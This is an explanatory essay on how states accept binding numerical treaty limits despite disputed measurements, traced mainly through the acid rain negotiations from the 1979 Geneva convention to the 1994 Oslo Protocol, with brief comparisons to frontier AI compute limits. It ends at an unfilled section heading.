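# Binding international commitments when the measurements are disputed: acid rain, other treaties and frontier AI

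## What does it mean to bind a state to a number that is hard to measure?

Many international agreements set numerical limits. States have accepted ceilings on the tonnes of sulphur they emit, the ozone-depleting chemicals they consume and the explosive yield of the nuclear devices they test underground. Researchers have proposed similar limits for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models), for example on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A state has a binding quantified commitment when it has a legal duty to keep a stated quantity at, above or below a stated number.

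A commitment to a numerical limit works only if someone can measure the quantity. Governments often begin negotiations disagreeing about the instruments, the method or what a reading means. They can settle the measurement first and then the limit, or accept a limit while they still disagree about measurement. The governments that concluded the 1979 convention on acid rain faced this choice with sulphur. Governments now face it with AI models, because experts disagree about what the test scores mean.

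### How a state becomes bound

A state takes on a treaty duty by consenting to it. The rules on consent are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers written agreements between states under international law, whatever their title. Usually, a representative signs the text and the state later ratifies it, which formally establishes its consent towards the other states, though a treaty can give signature alone this effect. The treaty must then enter into force. Most treaties set a condition for this, such as a minimum number of ratifications; otherwise, every negotiating state must first have consented. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. States outside the treaty have no duties under it unless they agree to them. A state that has signed subject to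 ratification has a much narrower duty, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

A state can sign a treaty without being bound by it, as the first international treaty on AI shows. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, which the European Union completed in May 2026. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that sponsored the treaty, says it takes effect only about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members, so on those figures it does not yet bind anyone.

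The law of state responsibility governs the consequences of a breach. Its standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. An act is wrongful if it is attributable to a state and breaches an obligation that binds the state at the time. The responsible state must stop and make full reparation for any injury by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or acknowledging the breach. After calling on the responsible state to comply, an injured state may also take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations towards that state, in proportion to the injury.

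These general rules contain no allowance for small excesses. If the limit is 100 tonnes, a state that releases 101 has broken it, unless the treaty provides a margin. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that is actually responsible for a breach, so a government that suspends its own obligations because of a faulty reading risks committing a breach itself.

A number also changes the kind of duty a state owes. Foster (2025), a law professor at the University of Auckland, reads the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change as requiring due diligence, meaning that states must do their utmost to mitigate climate change. Under that duty, states argue about how hard a government tried, but under a ceiling of 100 tonnes they argue about what the total was, so the outcome depends on the measurement.

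Private companies produce much of the pollution and train most frontier AI models. Under the Commission's articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if, for instance, the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but not merely because it operates there. A national ceiling avoids most of this difficulty because the state itself has a duty to keep the total down and must regulate its companies accordingly.

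### Framework conventions, protocols and pledges

Treaties go by many names, but the title normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the UN's published register of treaties. The relevant distinction here is between treaties that contain numbers and those that prepare for numbers to be set later.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves numerical duties to later protocols. InforMEA's *Framework convention*, an entry in a United Nations glossary of environmental law, describes its provisions as general, with the details to follow in subsequent agreements. Each protocol is also a treaty. InforMEA explains that states must sign and ratify it separately, so a government can join the framework without accepting the numerical duties. The usual example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone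 Layer, which set general obligations, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which set specific ones.

The two-stage form suits a subject on which the science is unfinished. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, recommended it for public health because of its record in environmental law, where states add protocols as scientific understanding improves or as political consensus develops. Governments can agree on a protocol before scientists do, and a government can still block one long after scientists have agreed.

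A political pledge creates no legal duty. Under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, states put forward actions against climate change, and Columbia University's *A “Legally Binding” Climate Agreement* (2010) records that China and India insisted that theirs were voluntary. It can be hard to tell a pledge from a treaty, and the International Law Commission is drafting guidance on how to do so. Fife's *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026) presents the provisional test, which is whether the participants intended to bind themselves. A clause that disclaims legal force is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, though other provisions may contradict it. A label such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle whether an agreement is binding.

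A single document can also contain both binding and non-binding commitments. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but not every provision in it creates a legal obligation (Bodansky 2016, *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*). We therefore have to check each clause to see whether it is binding.

Making a commitment legally binding does not guarantee that states will keep it, and Columbia University treats the belief that it does as a common mistake. Bodansky, in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, grants that legal force can signal commitment and give more assurance of compliance, but warns that it may lead states to stay out or promise less. He adds that nobody can say definitively how much legal force matters, and that transparency and precision can also make a significant difference. When a measurement is disputed, that precision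 is in doubt.

### Four things that can be uncertain

People who say "the science is uncertain" may doubt any of four things. The first is the quantity itself, such as how much sulphur a country emits or how capable an AI model is. The second is which state to attribute it to, since wind carries sulphur across borders and a company based in one country can train a model in a data centre in another. The third is whether the quantity causes the damage people fear, and how much of it. The fourth is the level at which harm begins, which determines how low a protective limit would have to be.

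An invented example shows why it helps to distinguish them. Two countries, Norland and Sudland, share a lake. Tanneries in both countries discharge salt into the lake, and the fish are dying. A draft treaty would limit each country to 100 tonnes of salt a year.

Suppose first that everybody agrees on the limit but the measurements are poor. Norland reports 95 tonnes, using a method that can be wrong by 20% in either direction, so the true figure lies between 76 and 114. Neither Norland nor Sudland can show whether Norland has complied with the treaty.

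Now suppose that the meters are perfect but the biologists disagree. Some think a parasite is killing the fish. Others blame the salt, but their estimates of the level at which fish begin to die range from 60 to 300 tonnes a year for the whole lake, which would mean a limit of anywhere from 30 to 150 tonnes for each country. Compliance would be easy to check, since a discharge of 130 tonnes breaks a limit of 100 whatever is killing the fish. Choosing the limit would be harder. Norland's tanners will ask why they should pay for a limit of 100 when 150 might do, or when the salt may be harmless. The negotiators, who don't know whether the salt kills fish or at what level, have no scientific reason to choose one figure over another, though they may still settle on one by bargaining.

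Doubt about attribution can cause problems at both stages. Suppose the only gauge is at the mouth of a river that runs through both countries, and it shows 190 tonnes. The two governments know the total but not each country's share, so they cannot divide the burden with confidence beforehand or identify which country is at fault afterwards.

The law makes a similar distinction between breach and harm. According to *Defining State obligations in a warming world*, a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, the International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that a claimant can establish a state's responsibility without proving causation, but to obtain reparation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. The Court divided the causal inquiry into two questions: whether human-caused climate change lies behind a given event or trend,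 and whether the damage can be linked to a particular state or group of states. So if Norland exceeds its 100 tonnes, Sudland can demand that it stop without settling the dispute about the parasite, but would have to settle that dispute to claim the value of the dead fish.

### Which measurement errors more data can cure

A reading is the sum of the true value, any systematic bias and some random error. Random error scatters readings above and below the true value, and averaging more readings reduces it. If single readings scatter by about 20 tonnes either way, the average of *n* independent readings scatters by about 20/√*n* tonnes, so averaging a hundred readings reduces the scatter to about 2 tonnes. The only obstacle to reducing random error this way is the cost of taking more readings.

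Systematic bias shifts every reading in the same direction, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it. A common source is the emission inventory, a country's own calculation of what it emits, which multiplies activity data by emission factors. If Norland's tanneries process 1,900 tonnes of hides a year and its officials assume 0.05 tonnes of salt for each tonne of hides, the inventory gives 95 tonnes. But if the true factor is 0.06, the tanneries discharge 114 tonnes and Norland is in breach. Counting the hides more carefully will not reveal this. Someone has to measure the discharge by an independent method and compare the results, and a government whose inventory errs in its own favour has little reason to do so.

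Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the property it is named after. Suppose the treaty calls its limit a limit on "toxicity", but the parties measure salt because that is easier. Salt is then a proxy, a quantity that the parties limit in place of the one that matters. If chromium from the same tanneries is killing the fish, the salt readings can be free of both random error and bias and still be useless as a measure of toxicity, and taking more of them would not help. The parties would have to decide what they mean by toxicity and then gather evidence on whether salt levels rise and fall with it. The same question applies to AI tests, where a high score in a virology exam may reflect recall of published answers more than an ability to help someone make a pathogen.

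Validating a measurement means showing, to the satisfaction of the parties, that it tracks what its users intend it to track, with a known error. The error need not be small, since negotiators can design a limit around it if they know its size. Satisfying the parties is a different kind of requirement, because a government that stands to lose from the result can keep declaring itself unsatisfied even after laboratories have estimated the error.

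### Validate first, bind now, or bind states to measure

One answer is to validate the measurements first, through joint research and agreed methods, and only then set a limit. Supporters argue that a government should not accept legal liability for a number that nobody can yet measure reliably. A false reading could make a compliant state look like a violator and expose it to countermeasures, while a real violator could use the error to avoid blame. Industries might spend heavily on reducing the wrong thing, and a figure that later proves mistaken could discredit the whole agreement. Supporters accept that any harm will continue in the meantime. They also need some way to decide when the evidence is good enough, because otherwise an unwilling government can always ask for another study.

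Others would have states adopt a limit now, based on the best estimate available, and revise it as measurements improve. They argue that harm may build up or become irreversible while states wait, that a rough limit can still push in the right direction, and that governments and companies invest in better measurement once a legal duty depends on it. The drawback is that the first number will probably be wrong to some extent, so some states will spend too much or others will do too little. Some states may also keep the old number after a revision, because under the United Nations convention on treaties, an amendment to a multilateral treaty binds only the parties that agree to it, unless the original treaty provides otherwise.

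The intermediate answer is to bind states first to measure and report, and to leave the numerical limit to a later protocol. Each government takes on a legal duty to keep an inventory by a common method, publish it and let others examine it. The Paris Agreement has a somewhat similar structure. Quartz's *Is the Paris climate agreement legally binding?* says that negotiators made the processes binding rather than the outcomes because binding outcomes would have needed the approval of two-thirds of a hostile United States Senate. Domestic politics shaped that decision more than doubt about measurement did. A reporting duty gives the parties common data and exposes disputes over method early, but a state can comply fully while its emissions rise. It also doesn't catch every error. If Norland and Sudland both adopt the factor of 0.05, their reports will be consistent with each other and both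 will be too low.

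## How did the acid rain negotiators get from no numbers to binding numbers?

European and North American governments signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, the framework convention on acid rain, in Geneva in November 1979. It set no numerical limits. In 1985 some of its members accepted a uniform 30% cut in sulphur emissions. In 1994 governments agreed on a second set of cuts, which varied by country according to the damage the sulphur did. At each step the negotiators either settled a dispute about measurement or found a way to agree without settling it.

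### Whose sulphur was it?

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that rain and surface water had become much more acidic over the previous decade. He published a detailed scientific report in 1968. According to Wettestad's *Acid Lessons?* (1996), Odén argued that sulphur from British and Central European industry caused much of the acidity, and that the acidity was harming Scandinavian lakes and fish.

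Odén could show a trend because others had already been collecting rainwater. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces his data to a network that Hans Egnér set up in Sweden in 1947 to find out how much the air contributed to fertilising crops. Egnér and others extended it to the rest of Europe in 1954, and Odén added a Scandinavian network for surface water in 1961. These records showed that the water was changing, but not which country the sulphur came from.

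Other governments doubted that much sulphur pollution crossed borders. Sweden took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western industrial states. The OECD's air pollution committee regarded sulphur dioxide as a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, changed the committee's mind by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. Eleven countries then joined an OECD study, which ran from 1972 to 1977.

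The participants compiled emission inventories, measured sulphur in air and rain at about 70 ground stations and from aircraft, and built a model linking the emissions to the measurements. They used the model to prepare "blame matrices", tables that estimated how much sulphur each country sent to each of the others. They concluded that sulphur travels long distances and that emissions from abroad measurably affect the air in every European country. Grennfelt and colleagues note that governments still doubted the size of these flows. A government could therefore accept the general finding but still dispute its own share of the blame.

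### A convention without numbers

Sulphur also crossed the Iron Curtain, so a wider study needed the Soviet bloc to take part. The negotiations moved to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, where both blocs had seats. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects accounts of the talks by participants, who do not always agree about motives.

Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who later chaired the convention's governing body, writes that the Soviet Union was looking for an environmental subject for East-West cooperation. Soviet scientists had also found that the European part of the country received several times more acid deposition from the west than it sent there, and they put the annual damage to agriculture at more than $150 million. Norway and Sweden wanted a convention because their lakes were losing their fish.

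The British delegation openly doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Norway and Sweden answered with figures showing that several times more sulphur fell on their territory than they emitted. At the end of 1978, the first results of a new Europe-wide monitoring programme supported those figures, and the British doubt became hard to sustain. West Germany and France then argued that too few countries had a stake in the problem.

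The Nordic countries also proposed specific emission cuts, but the proposal failed. Willem Kakebeeke, who took part for the Netherlands, recalls that most Western governments refused because they did not believe the Eastern countries would carry out such cuts. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia opposed firm commitments because they did not know whether they could reduce their emissions. Better measurements of how sulphur travels would not have resolved either concern.

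The governments therefore agreed on a framework convention that had, in the words of the legal scholar Armin Rosencranz, "no numerical goals, limits, timetables, abatement measures or enforcement provisions" (quoted in Byrne 2015, *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*). Its members promised only to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent air pollution". The drafters deliberately left out any article on future protocols because some Western governments did not want to consider extending the convention. The convention did require members to exchange information, consult, and carry out research and monitoring. It entered into force in March 1983.

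### Who measured what, and who paid

The monitoring programme is called EMEP, after its short name, European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme. Its steering body first met in August 1977, two years before governments signed the convention that adopted the programme.

EMEP divided the work between governments and three international centres. Each government calculated and reported its own emissions. National laboratories collected air and rain at monitoring stations and analysed the samples. A Chemical Coordinating Centre checked the quality of their results, and two meteorological centres, in Oslo and Moscow, modelled how the pollution moved.

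The national results were at first hard to compare. EMEP organised round-robin exercises, in which laboratories tested their methods against one another. Sliggers and Kakebeeke credit these exercises with a major improvement. Staff from the chemical centre also visited the stations, though some Eastern governments were slow to let them in.

di Primio (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime*, explains how the model worked. Using weather data, the modellers followed masses of air across Europe. The air picked up pollutants as it passed over emission sources, and the pollutants changed chemically on the way. Some came down in rain or snow (wet deposition) and some settled directly on the ground (dry deposition). By adding up what reached each country from each source, the centres produced a source-receptor matrix, a table estimating how much of each country's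 pollution lands in each other country.

Negotiators could use such a table to see how much of a country's sulphur came from abroad. According to the matrix for 2000, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke reproduce, about 74,300 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway that year. Norwegian sources accounted for only 3,700 tonnes of it, or 5%, so Norway could have done little to reduce the total by cutting its own emissions. British sources accounted for 13,300 tonnes, or 18%, which was slightly more than the 13,100 tonnes Norway emitted in total.

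The centres checked the model's results against the station readings. Di Primio reports that the annual averages came to agree reasonably well over time, although analysts had to discard some of the measurements. Where the two differed, the cause could be the model's design, the station readings or the emission figures that governments had supplied. If a country understated its emissions, the model would calculate too little deposition downwind, but the gap between the model and the readings would not identify the country responsible. Di Primio concludes that EMEP's data were necessary but not sufficient for verifying compliance. Its centres were national laboratories, and no international body had its own means of inspecting the emission sources.

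Military secrecy made the modelling harder still. The model required the location of emissions within each country, so EMEP divided Europe into a grid and asked for the emissions in each square. The Soviet Union refused, because such a map would reveal where its industry was. It offered instead its national total and its own calculation of the sulphur crossing its western border. In Oslo in November 1978, experts discussed an arrangement in which the Moscow centre would report this flow for each 150-kilometre stretch of border, at intervals of six hours or less, and the Oslo centre would do the same for sulphur moving east. Until 1991 the Moscow centre also made these calculations for the Soviet Union's allies. Western governments accepted a Soviet figure that they could compare with their own model but could not reproduce from the underlying data.

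At first, each country paid for its own stations, while the United Nations Environment Programme, the Nordic countries and the Soviet Union supported the centres, with voluntary contributions from others. In September 1984 governments agreed the convention's first protocol, which obliged its parties to share the cost of EMEP's centres in proportions derived from the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, although Canada and the United States continued to contribute voluntarily. Twenty years later the centres cost only about $2.1 million a year, of which Germany owed about $488,000 and Latvia $500.

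### Why 30 per cent?

In June 1983, at the first meeting of the convention's governing body, Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every member cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. They found more support than they had in 1979, mainly because West Germany had changed sides. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich had warned that sulphur deposition was altering forest soils and releasing aluminium, and newspapers were soon full of pictures of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues describe the alarms as often exaggerated. Surveys did find thinning tree crowns, but scientists struggled to show that acid deposition was the cause, or the only one. The older evidence on Scandinavian lakes had persuaded few governments outside the region.

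Ten countries committed to the 30% cut in Ottawa in March 1984, in a declaration that was not legally binding. They became known as the 30% Club. A larger conference in Munich that June asked for a binding agreement. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate, recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke the calculation that persuaded officials there over one afternoon and evening. Equipment that removes sulphur from chimney gases could cut a power plant's emissions by 80 to 95%. Fitting it to all power plants would lower national emissions by about 30% in most countries, and switching fuels would lower them further.

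This calculation was based on what was feasible, not on the state of the lakes and forests. Jost himself finds it hard to say whether the officials were making a scientific evaluation or a political assessment, and he calls the scientific basis for the figure poor. The United States and Britain objected at the time that the science did not justify this particular target, and Lars Björkbom, who later chaired the convention's working group on strategies, agrees.

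The Soviet Union had its own reasons for accepting the figure. Sokolovsky explains that the country was already replacing coal and oil with natural gas and expected its European emissions to fall by at least 43% by 1993. Meeting the figure would therefore have required little extra effort. Björkbom thinks Moscow probably also saw a chance to divide the NATO countries while they were arguing over new American missiles in Europe.

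The treaty, the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985), is very short. The parties must reduce "their national annual sulphur emissions or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Each must report its emissions every year and explain how it calculated them, but the treaty prescribes no common method and allows no margin for error. Twenty-one states signed it in Helsinki in July 1985, and it entered into force in September 1987, after 16 of them had completed the procedure for joining.

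The words "or their transboundary fluxes" were included for the Soviet Union. They let a state choose whether the limit applied to its emissions or to the pollution that crossed its borders, so Soviet officials could accept a numerical limit without publishing a map of their industry. The drawback is that fluxes have to be calculated with a model and can't be read from a national inventory. A large country could also, in principle, meet a limit on fluxes by closing plants near its western border while its emissions rose elsewhere.

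### Why a flat percentage needed less science

Albin (1993), in *Negotiating the Acid Rain Problem in Europe*, gives two reasons why negotiators so often settle on equal treatment. It matches a common intuition about fairness, and it is simple enough that governments can coordinate on it and defend it at home. A flat percentage cut also requires much less scientific input. To apply a 30% cut, the parties need only each country's emissions in the baseline year and the target year. They do not need to agree on where the sulphur lands, how much an ecosystem can tolerate or what it costs each country to cut a tonne.

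A percentage cut can be measured correctly even when the inventory is biased. Suppose a country really emits 100 units in 1980 and 70 in 1993, but its officials use an emission factor that is 20% too low. They will report 80 and 56, which is still a cut of 30%. The bias cancels because it affects both years equally. It stops cancelling if the officials change their method in between, or if the country shifts to fuels with a different error. The 1985 duty therefore depended more on consistent inventories than on accurate ones, whereas a limit stated in tonnes would have needed both.

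A flat percentage cut was simple, but Albin points out that there was no objective way to choose the percentage, the base year or the deadline. The base year was the most contentious. The United States and Britain, which both stayed out of the protocol, had wanted an earlier one that would credit them with cuts they made before 1980. Most of the other governments thought those cuts too small to count. A flat percentage also doesn't reflect the fact that a tonne of sulphur does far more harm on thin Scandinavian soil than on soil that can neutralise acid.

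Governments used the flat approach again for nitrogen oxides, the other main cause of acid rain. Twenty-five countries, this time including the United States and Britain, agreed in the 1988 Sofia Protocol to hold their emissions at 1987 levels from 1994 onwards and to negotiate reductions later. The same year, the convention's governing body decided that the next round of limits, for both sulphur and nitrogen, should be based on the harm the pollution did.

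### Mapping what the land can take

The negotiators' new starting point was the critical load, the highest deposition of a pollutant at which long-term harm to an ecosystem is unlikely. Nordic scientists had developed the idea in a 1986 report and at a 1988 workshop. For acidity, the critical load depends largely on the soil, so deposition that has little effect in one place can slowly acidify a lake in another.

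Some governments wanted this approach for practical reasons. Sokolovsky writes that Soviet experts saw several countries stay out of the Helsinki Protocol and concluded that identical obligations for everyone were unproductive. A second round of equal percentage cuts would also have been expensive. Most of the cheap reductions were in southern and eastern Europe, while the most sensitive land was in the north, so some countries would have had to pay for cuts that protected little.

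The governing body asked every party to map its own critical loads, and a Dutch centre wrote the manuals and combined the results. By 1991, when the centre produced the first European map, 14 parties had nominated national teams. For the other countries, the centre made its own estimates from general data on soils, forest cover and climate. A single grid square can contain many ecosystems with different critical loads, and the critical load for the whole square was already partly a policy choice. Byrne reports that the negotiators left the most sensitive 5% of each square out of the targets because protecting it would have cost too much.

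### From the map to national ceilings

Negotiators turned the map into obligations using integrated assessment models, which combine emissions, atmospheric transport, ecological limits and costs in one calculation. The best known is RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna where scientists from both blocs worked together, began building it in 1983. The negotiators also received results from two British-based models, ASAM at Imperial College London and CASM at the Stockholm Environment Institute in York. Comparing the three models was the accepted way of dealing with uncertainty, but all three took their transport data from EMEP and their critical loads from the same map, so an error in either would have affected all of them.

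Early calculations showed that no feasible policy could bring deposition below the critical load everywhere in Europe, so the negotiators needed an intermediate target. They first invited governments to set "target loads" for their own territory. This failed because there were no agreed guidelines, and a government that set itself a strict target could impose heavy costs on its neighbours. The negotiators also examined limits of 50% and 100% above the critical load.

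In 1992 the Norwegian delegation suggested the rule that the negotiators eventually used, which was to reduce the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere. This is called gap closure, and the final negotiating scenario set the percentage at 60. If *D* is the present deposition in a square and *C* is its critical load, the target *T* is

*T* = *D* − 0.6 × (*D* − *C*).

Suppose an invented square receives 2.0 grams of sulphur per square metre each year and has a critical load of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and 60% of it is 0.9, so the target is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. This is still more than twice the critical load. The table compares this square with two other invented squares, and compares closing 60% of the gap with a flat 30% cut in deposition.

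| Square | Deposition now | Critical load | Target with 60% gap closure | Deposition after a flat 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, heavily polluted | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Sensitive, lightly polluted | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Robust soil | 0.8 | 1.5 | no cut needed | 0.56 |

The flat cut does too little in the first square and more than necessary in the other two. Gap closure instead cuts the excess in every overloaded square by the same percentage, which keeps some of the political appeal of equal treatment.

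The rule also reduces the effect of errors in the map. The formula is equivalent to *T* = 0.4*D* + 0.6*C*, so an error in the critical load changes the target by only 60% of its size. If the true critical load of the first square were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the correct target would be 0.98, not 1.1. If the negotiators had required deposition to fall all the way to the critical load, the target would have been off by the full 0.2.

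The model uses the source-receptor matrix and an estimate of what reductions cost in each country to work out which countries should cut their emissions to meet a square's target. Suppose that of the 2.0 grams falling on the first square, 1.2 come from Norland, 0.6 from Sudland and 0.2 from sources outside the treaty. Removing 0.1 grams from the square costs 1 million a year in Norland and 3 million in Sudland. If each country halves its emissions, Norland removes 0.6 grams for 6 million and Sudland removes 0.3 grams for 9 million, a total of 15 million. If only Norland cuts its emissions, by 75%, removing the same 0.9 grams costs 9 million.

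In reality the cost per tonne rises as a country cuts more deeply, and each country's emissions reach many squares at once. The model therefore searches for the set of national emissions with the lowest total cost at which every square meets its target. In symbols, it minimises the sum of the national costs *c*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ), subject to the condition that

Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ ≤ *T*ⱼ for every square *j*.

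Here *E*ᵢ is the emission of country *i*, *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of it that lands in square *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the deposition from sources outside the treaty. A flat percentage cut requires only the *E*ᵢ, while the differentiated version also requires thousands of transfer shares *a*ᵢⱼ, a critical load for every square and a cost curve for every country. A government that dislikes its ceiling can dispute any of these.

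The least-cost solution also divides the burden unevenly. Norland would pay 9 million instead of 6, partly so that Sudland could pay nothing, and the calculation includes no compensation.

### How far did the ceilings depart from the model?

The negotiators started their final bargaining from the RAINS scenario with 60% gap closure. This led to the Oslo Protocol of June 1994, which 26 parties signed. The pledges varied as widely as the method implied. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87% and Greece by 4%. Sliggers and Kakebeeke report an estimate that this allocation saved several billion euros a year compared with flat cuts that would have protected the same ecosystems.

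According to Byrne, the governments cited costs and negotiated weaker reductions than the modelling had indicated. Byrne says they finally aimed to close 60% of the gap, while Wettestad, writing two years after the signing, says at least 50%. With 50%, the target for the first invented square would be 1.25 instead of 1.1. Wettestad adds that Britain, which accepted an 80% cut from 1980 levels by 2010, would still be emitting about 50% more than the critical loads allowed. The model thus strongly influenced how the cuts differed between countries, but the governments decided how deep the cuts would be.

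Scientists had not removed the doubt from the calculation either. *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, by Suutari, Amann and colleagues, analyses the uncertainties in RAINS and acknowledges considerable uncertainty in almost every part of such models, including the emission inventories and the transport of pollutants. By 1994 the governments had nevertheless accepted the data and the method as a basis for negotiation. They had supplied many of the figures themselves, and their own experts had helped review the models.

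### The order in which the duties came

The duty to cooperate on monitoring became binding in 1983, and the 1984 protocol added a duty to pay for it. Governments agreed on the crude 30% figure in 1985 and on numbers that reflected effects in 1994. By 1985 the monitoring had made it harder to deny that sulphur crossed borders, but the negotiators did not derive the 30% figure from EMEP's matrix. The 1994 negotiators could not have calculated their ceilings without that matrix.

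Nobody had planned for monitoring to come before binding numbers. The Nordic governments asked for emission cuts in the 1970s and got monitoring because the other governments would not accept a number. Most of the others later did accept one, and Kakebeeke concludes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that public alarm about forests influenced them more than any advance in measurement. Scientists were still arguing then about what was killing the trees.

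## Did the countries that signed early do better than those that waited?

Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, lists Canada among the Helsinki Protocol's signatories, but not Britain or the United States. Both the British and American governments paid for research first and accepted binding limits on sulphur later. Comparing them with the early signatories is difficult because each government chose whether to sign.

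### What Britain and the United States doubted

By the mid-1980s the British government accepted that some of its sulphur reached Scandinavia, but objected that nobody had shown what a 30% cut would achieve. Deposition in Norway might fall by less than 30%, and the fish might not come back even if it fell by the full 30%. Ministers also pointed out that British emissions had been falling since about 1970. Most of the cost of a cut would have fallen on the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that ran the power stations of England and Wales.

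The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, argued that scientists could not yet say which power plants were acidifying which lakes. It did not want to impose costs of billions of dollars a year on the Midwest's coal-burning states before it knew how much the north-east would benefit. It too claimed credit for cuts American plants had already made under the Clean Air Act of 1970.

Some of these doubts were fair. Sulphur dioxide turns into acid by reacting with other chemicals in the air, and if those are scarce, cutting sulphur dioxide may not reduce the acid by much. In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council found no evidence of a strong effect of this kind in eastern North America, at least in averages over a year and a large area. The doubt about the fish was partly right, because acidified soils go on releasing stored sulphur for years. Critics could also fairly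 ask why the figure was 30%. The American doubt about individual power plants was a weaker reason for staying out, because a country can cut its total emissions by a percentage without tracing a particular plant's sulphur to a particular lake.

### Two research programmes

In 1983 the Central Electricity Generating Board and the National Coal Board gave £5 million for a five-year study of why fish were disappearing from Norwegian and Swedish waters. Because the sponsors had an obvious interest in the answer, the Royal Society ran the study together with the Norwegian and Swedish academies of science. The study became known as the Surface Waters Acidification Programme.

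Its researchers drilled cores from lake-bed mud and identified the remains of diatoms, microscopic algae whose species differ in how much acid they tolerate. The diatoms in each layer therefore show how acidic the lake was when the layer formed. The cores showed that sensitive lakes had become more acidic since the mid-nineteenth century, and the same layers contained soot from burning coal and oil. When the programme ended in 1990, its scientists concluded that sulphur deposition was the main cause. They also explained that the fish died because acid water dissolves aluminium out of the soil, and that the aluminium is most toxic where the water contains little calcium.

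British policy had already changed by then. In September 1986 the government approved plans to fit sulphur-removing equipment at three large coal-fired power stations. In 1988 it accepted a European Community directive that required Britain to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from its existing large combustion plants to 60% below 1980 levels by 2003. Officials had access to early results from the programme in 1986, but they were also under strong pressure from Scandinavia and other Community members.

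The American programme was much larger. Congress created the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980, and it cost more than $500 million. Its scientists surveyed lakes, streams, forests, crops and buildings, and modelled how pollution moved across the country. They found that about 4% of the lakes in the sensitive regions they surveyed were acidic, and that acid deposition was the main cause in about three-quarters of those. They found no general decline of forests due to acid rain, though it was harming red spruce on high mountains. Outside scientists objected that the summary of the programme's 1987 interim report played down the damage.

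In the autumn of 1990, without waiting for the final assessment, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level and to cap emissions from power plants. The politics had changed more than the science. George H. W. Bush had promised action on acid rain, and a senator from Maine had replaced one from West Virginia, a coal state, as majority leader.

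### The dispute between the United States and Canada

Roughly half the acid deposition in eastern Canada came from the United States, so Canada could not protect its lakes alone. In August 1980 the two governments signed a memorandum of intent, promising to negotiate an agreement on cross-border air pollution, and set up joint working groups to establish the facts.

In 1982 Canada offered to halve its emissions in the east if the United States did the same. The Reagan administration refused and called for more research. The working groups reported in 1983 without agreeing on a limit. Their Canadian members proposed a maximum of 20 kilograms of wet sulphate per hectare per year to protect all but the most sensitive waters, while the American members thought the evidence could not support any number. Both sides had largely the same deposition data, but they disagreed about the level at which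 harm begins and how sure they had to be before naming one.

Canada then went ahead without the United States, joining the 30% Club in 1984. In 1985 the federal government began reaching agreements with the seven eastern provinces to halve their emissions by 1994. That year Reagan and the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, each appointed an envoy to study acid rain. The envoys reported in January 1986 that it was a serious problem for both countries. They recommended a $5 billion programme to demonstrate cleaner ways of burning coal, but no schedule for cutting emissions.

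The United States and Canada signed their Air Quality Agreement in March 1991, four months after the American amendments became law. It bound the United States to the 10-million-ton reduction and Canada to ceilings of 2.3 million tonnes in the eastern provinces and, later, 3.2 million tonnes nationally. Both governments had already adopted these goals at home, and the agreement made them harder to abandon.

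The main harm from the delay was that more sulphur fell on soils that recover slowly. The benefits are less clear. The American law let power plants trade emission allowances, so the plants that could cut emissions most cheaply made most of the cuts. But economists had developed that idea independently of the research programme, and a government that had signed in 1985 could have met its limit in the same way. The British programme did produce the kind of knowledge needed for the 1994 limits, which depended on critical loads, though a flat percentage cut does not require it.

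Britain stayed out of the protocol, but its emissions still fell by about a third between 1980 and 1993, more than the protocol would have required. They fell partly because British industry burned less coal and oil. Some of the countries that joined might therefore also have met the target without the protocol.

### Would the signatories have cut their emissions without a treaty?

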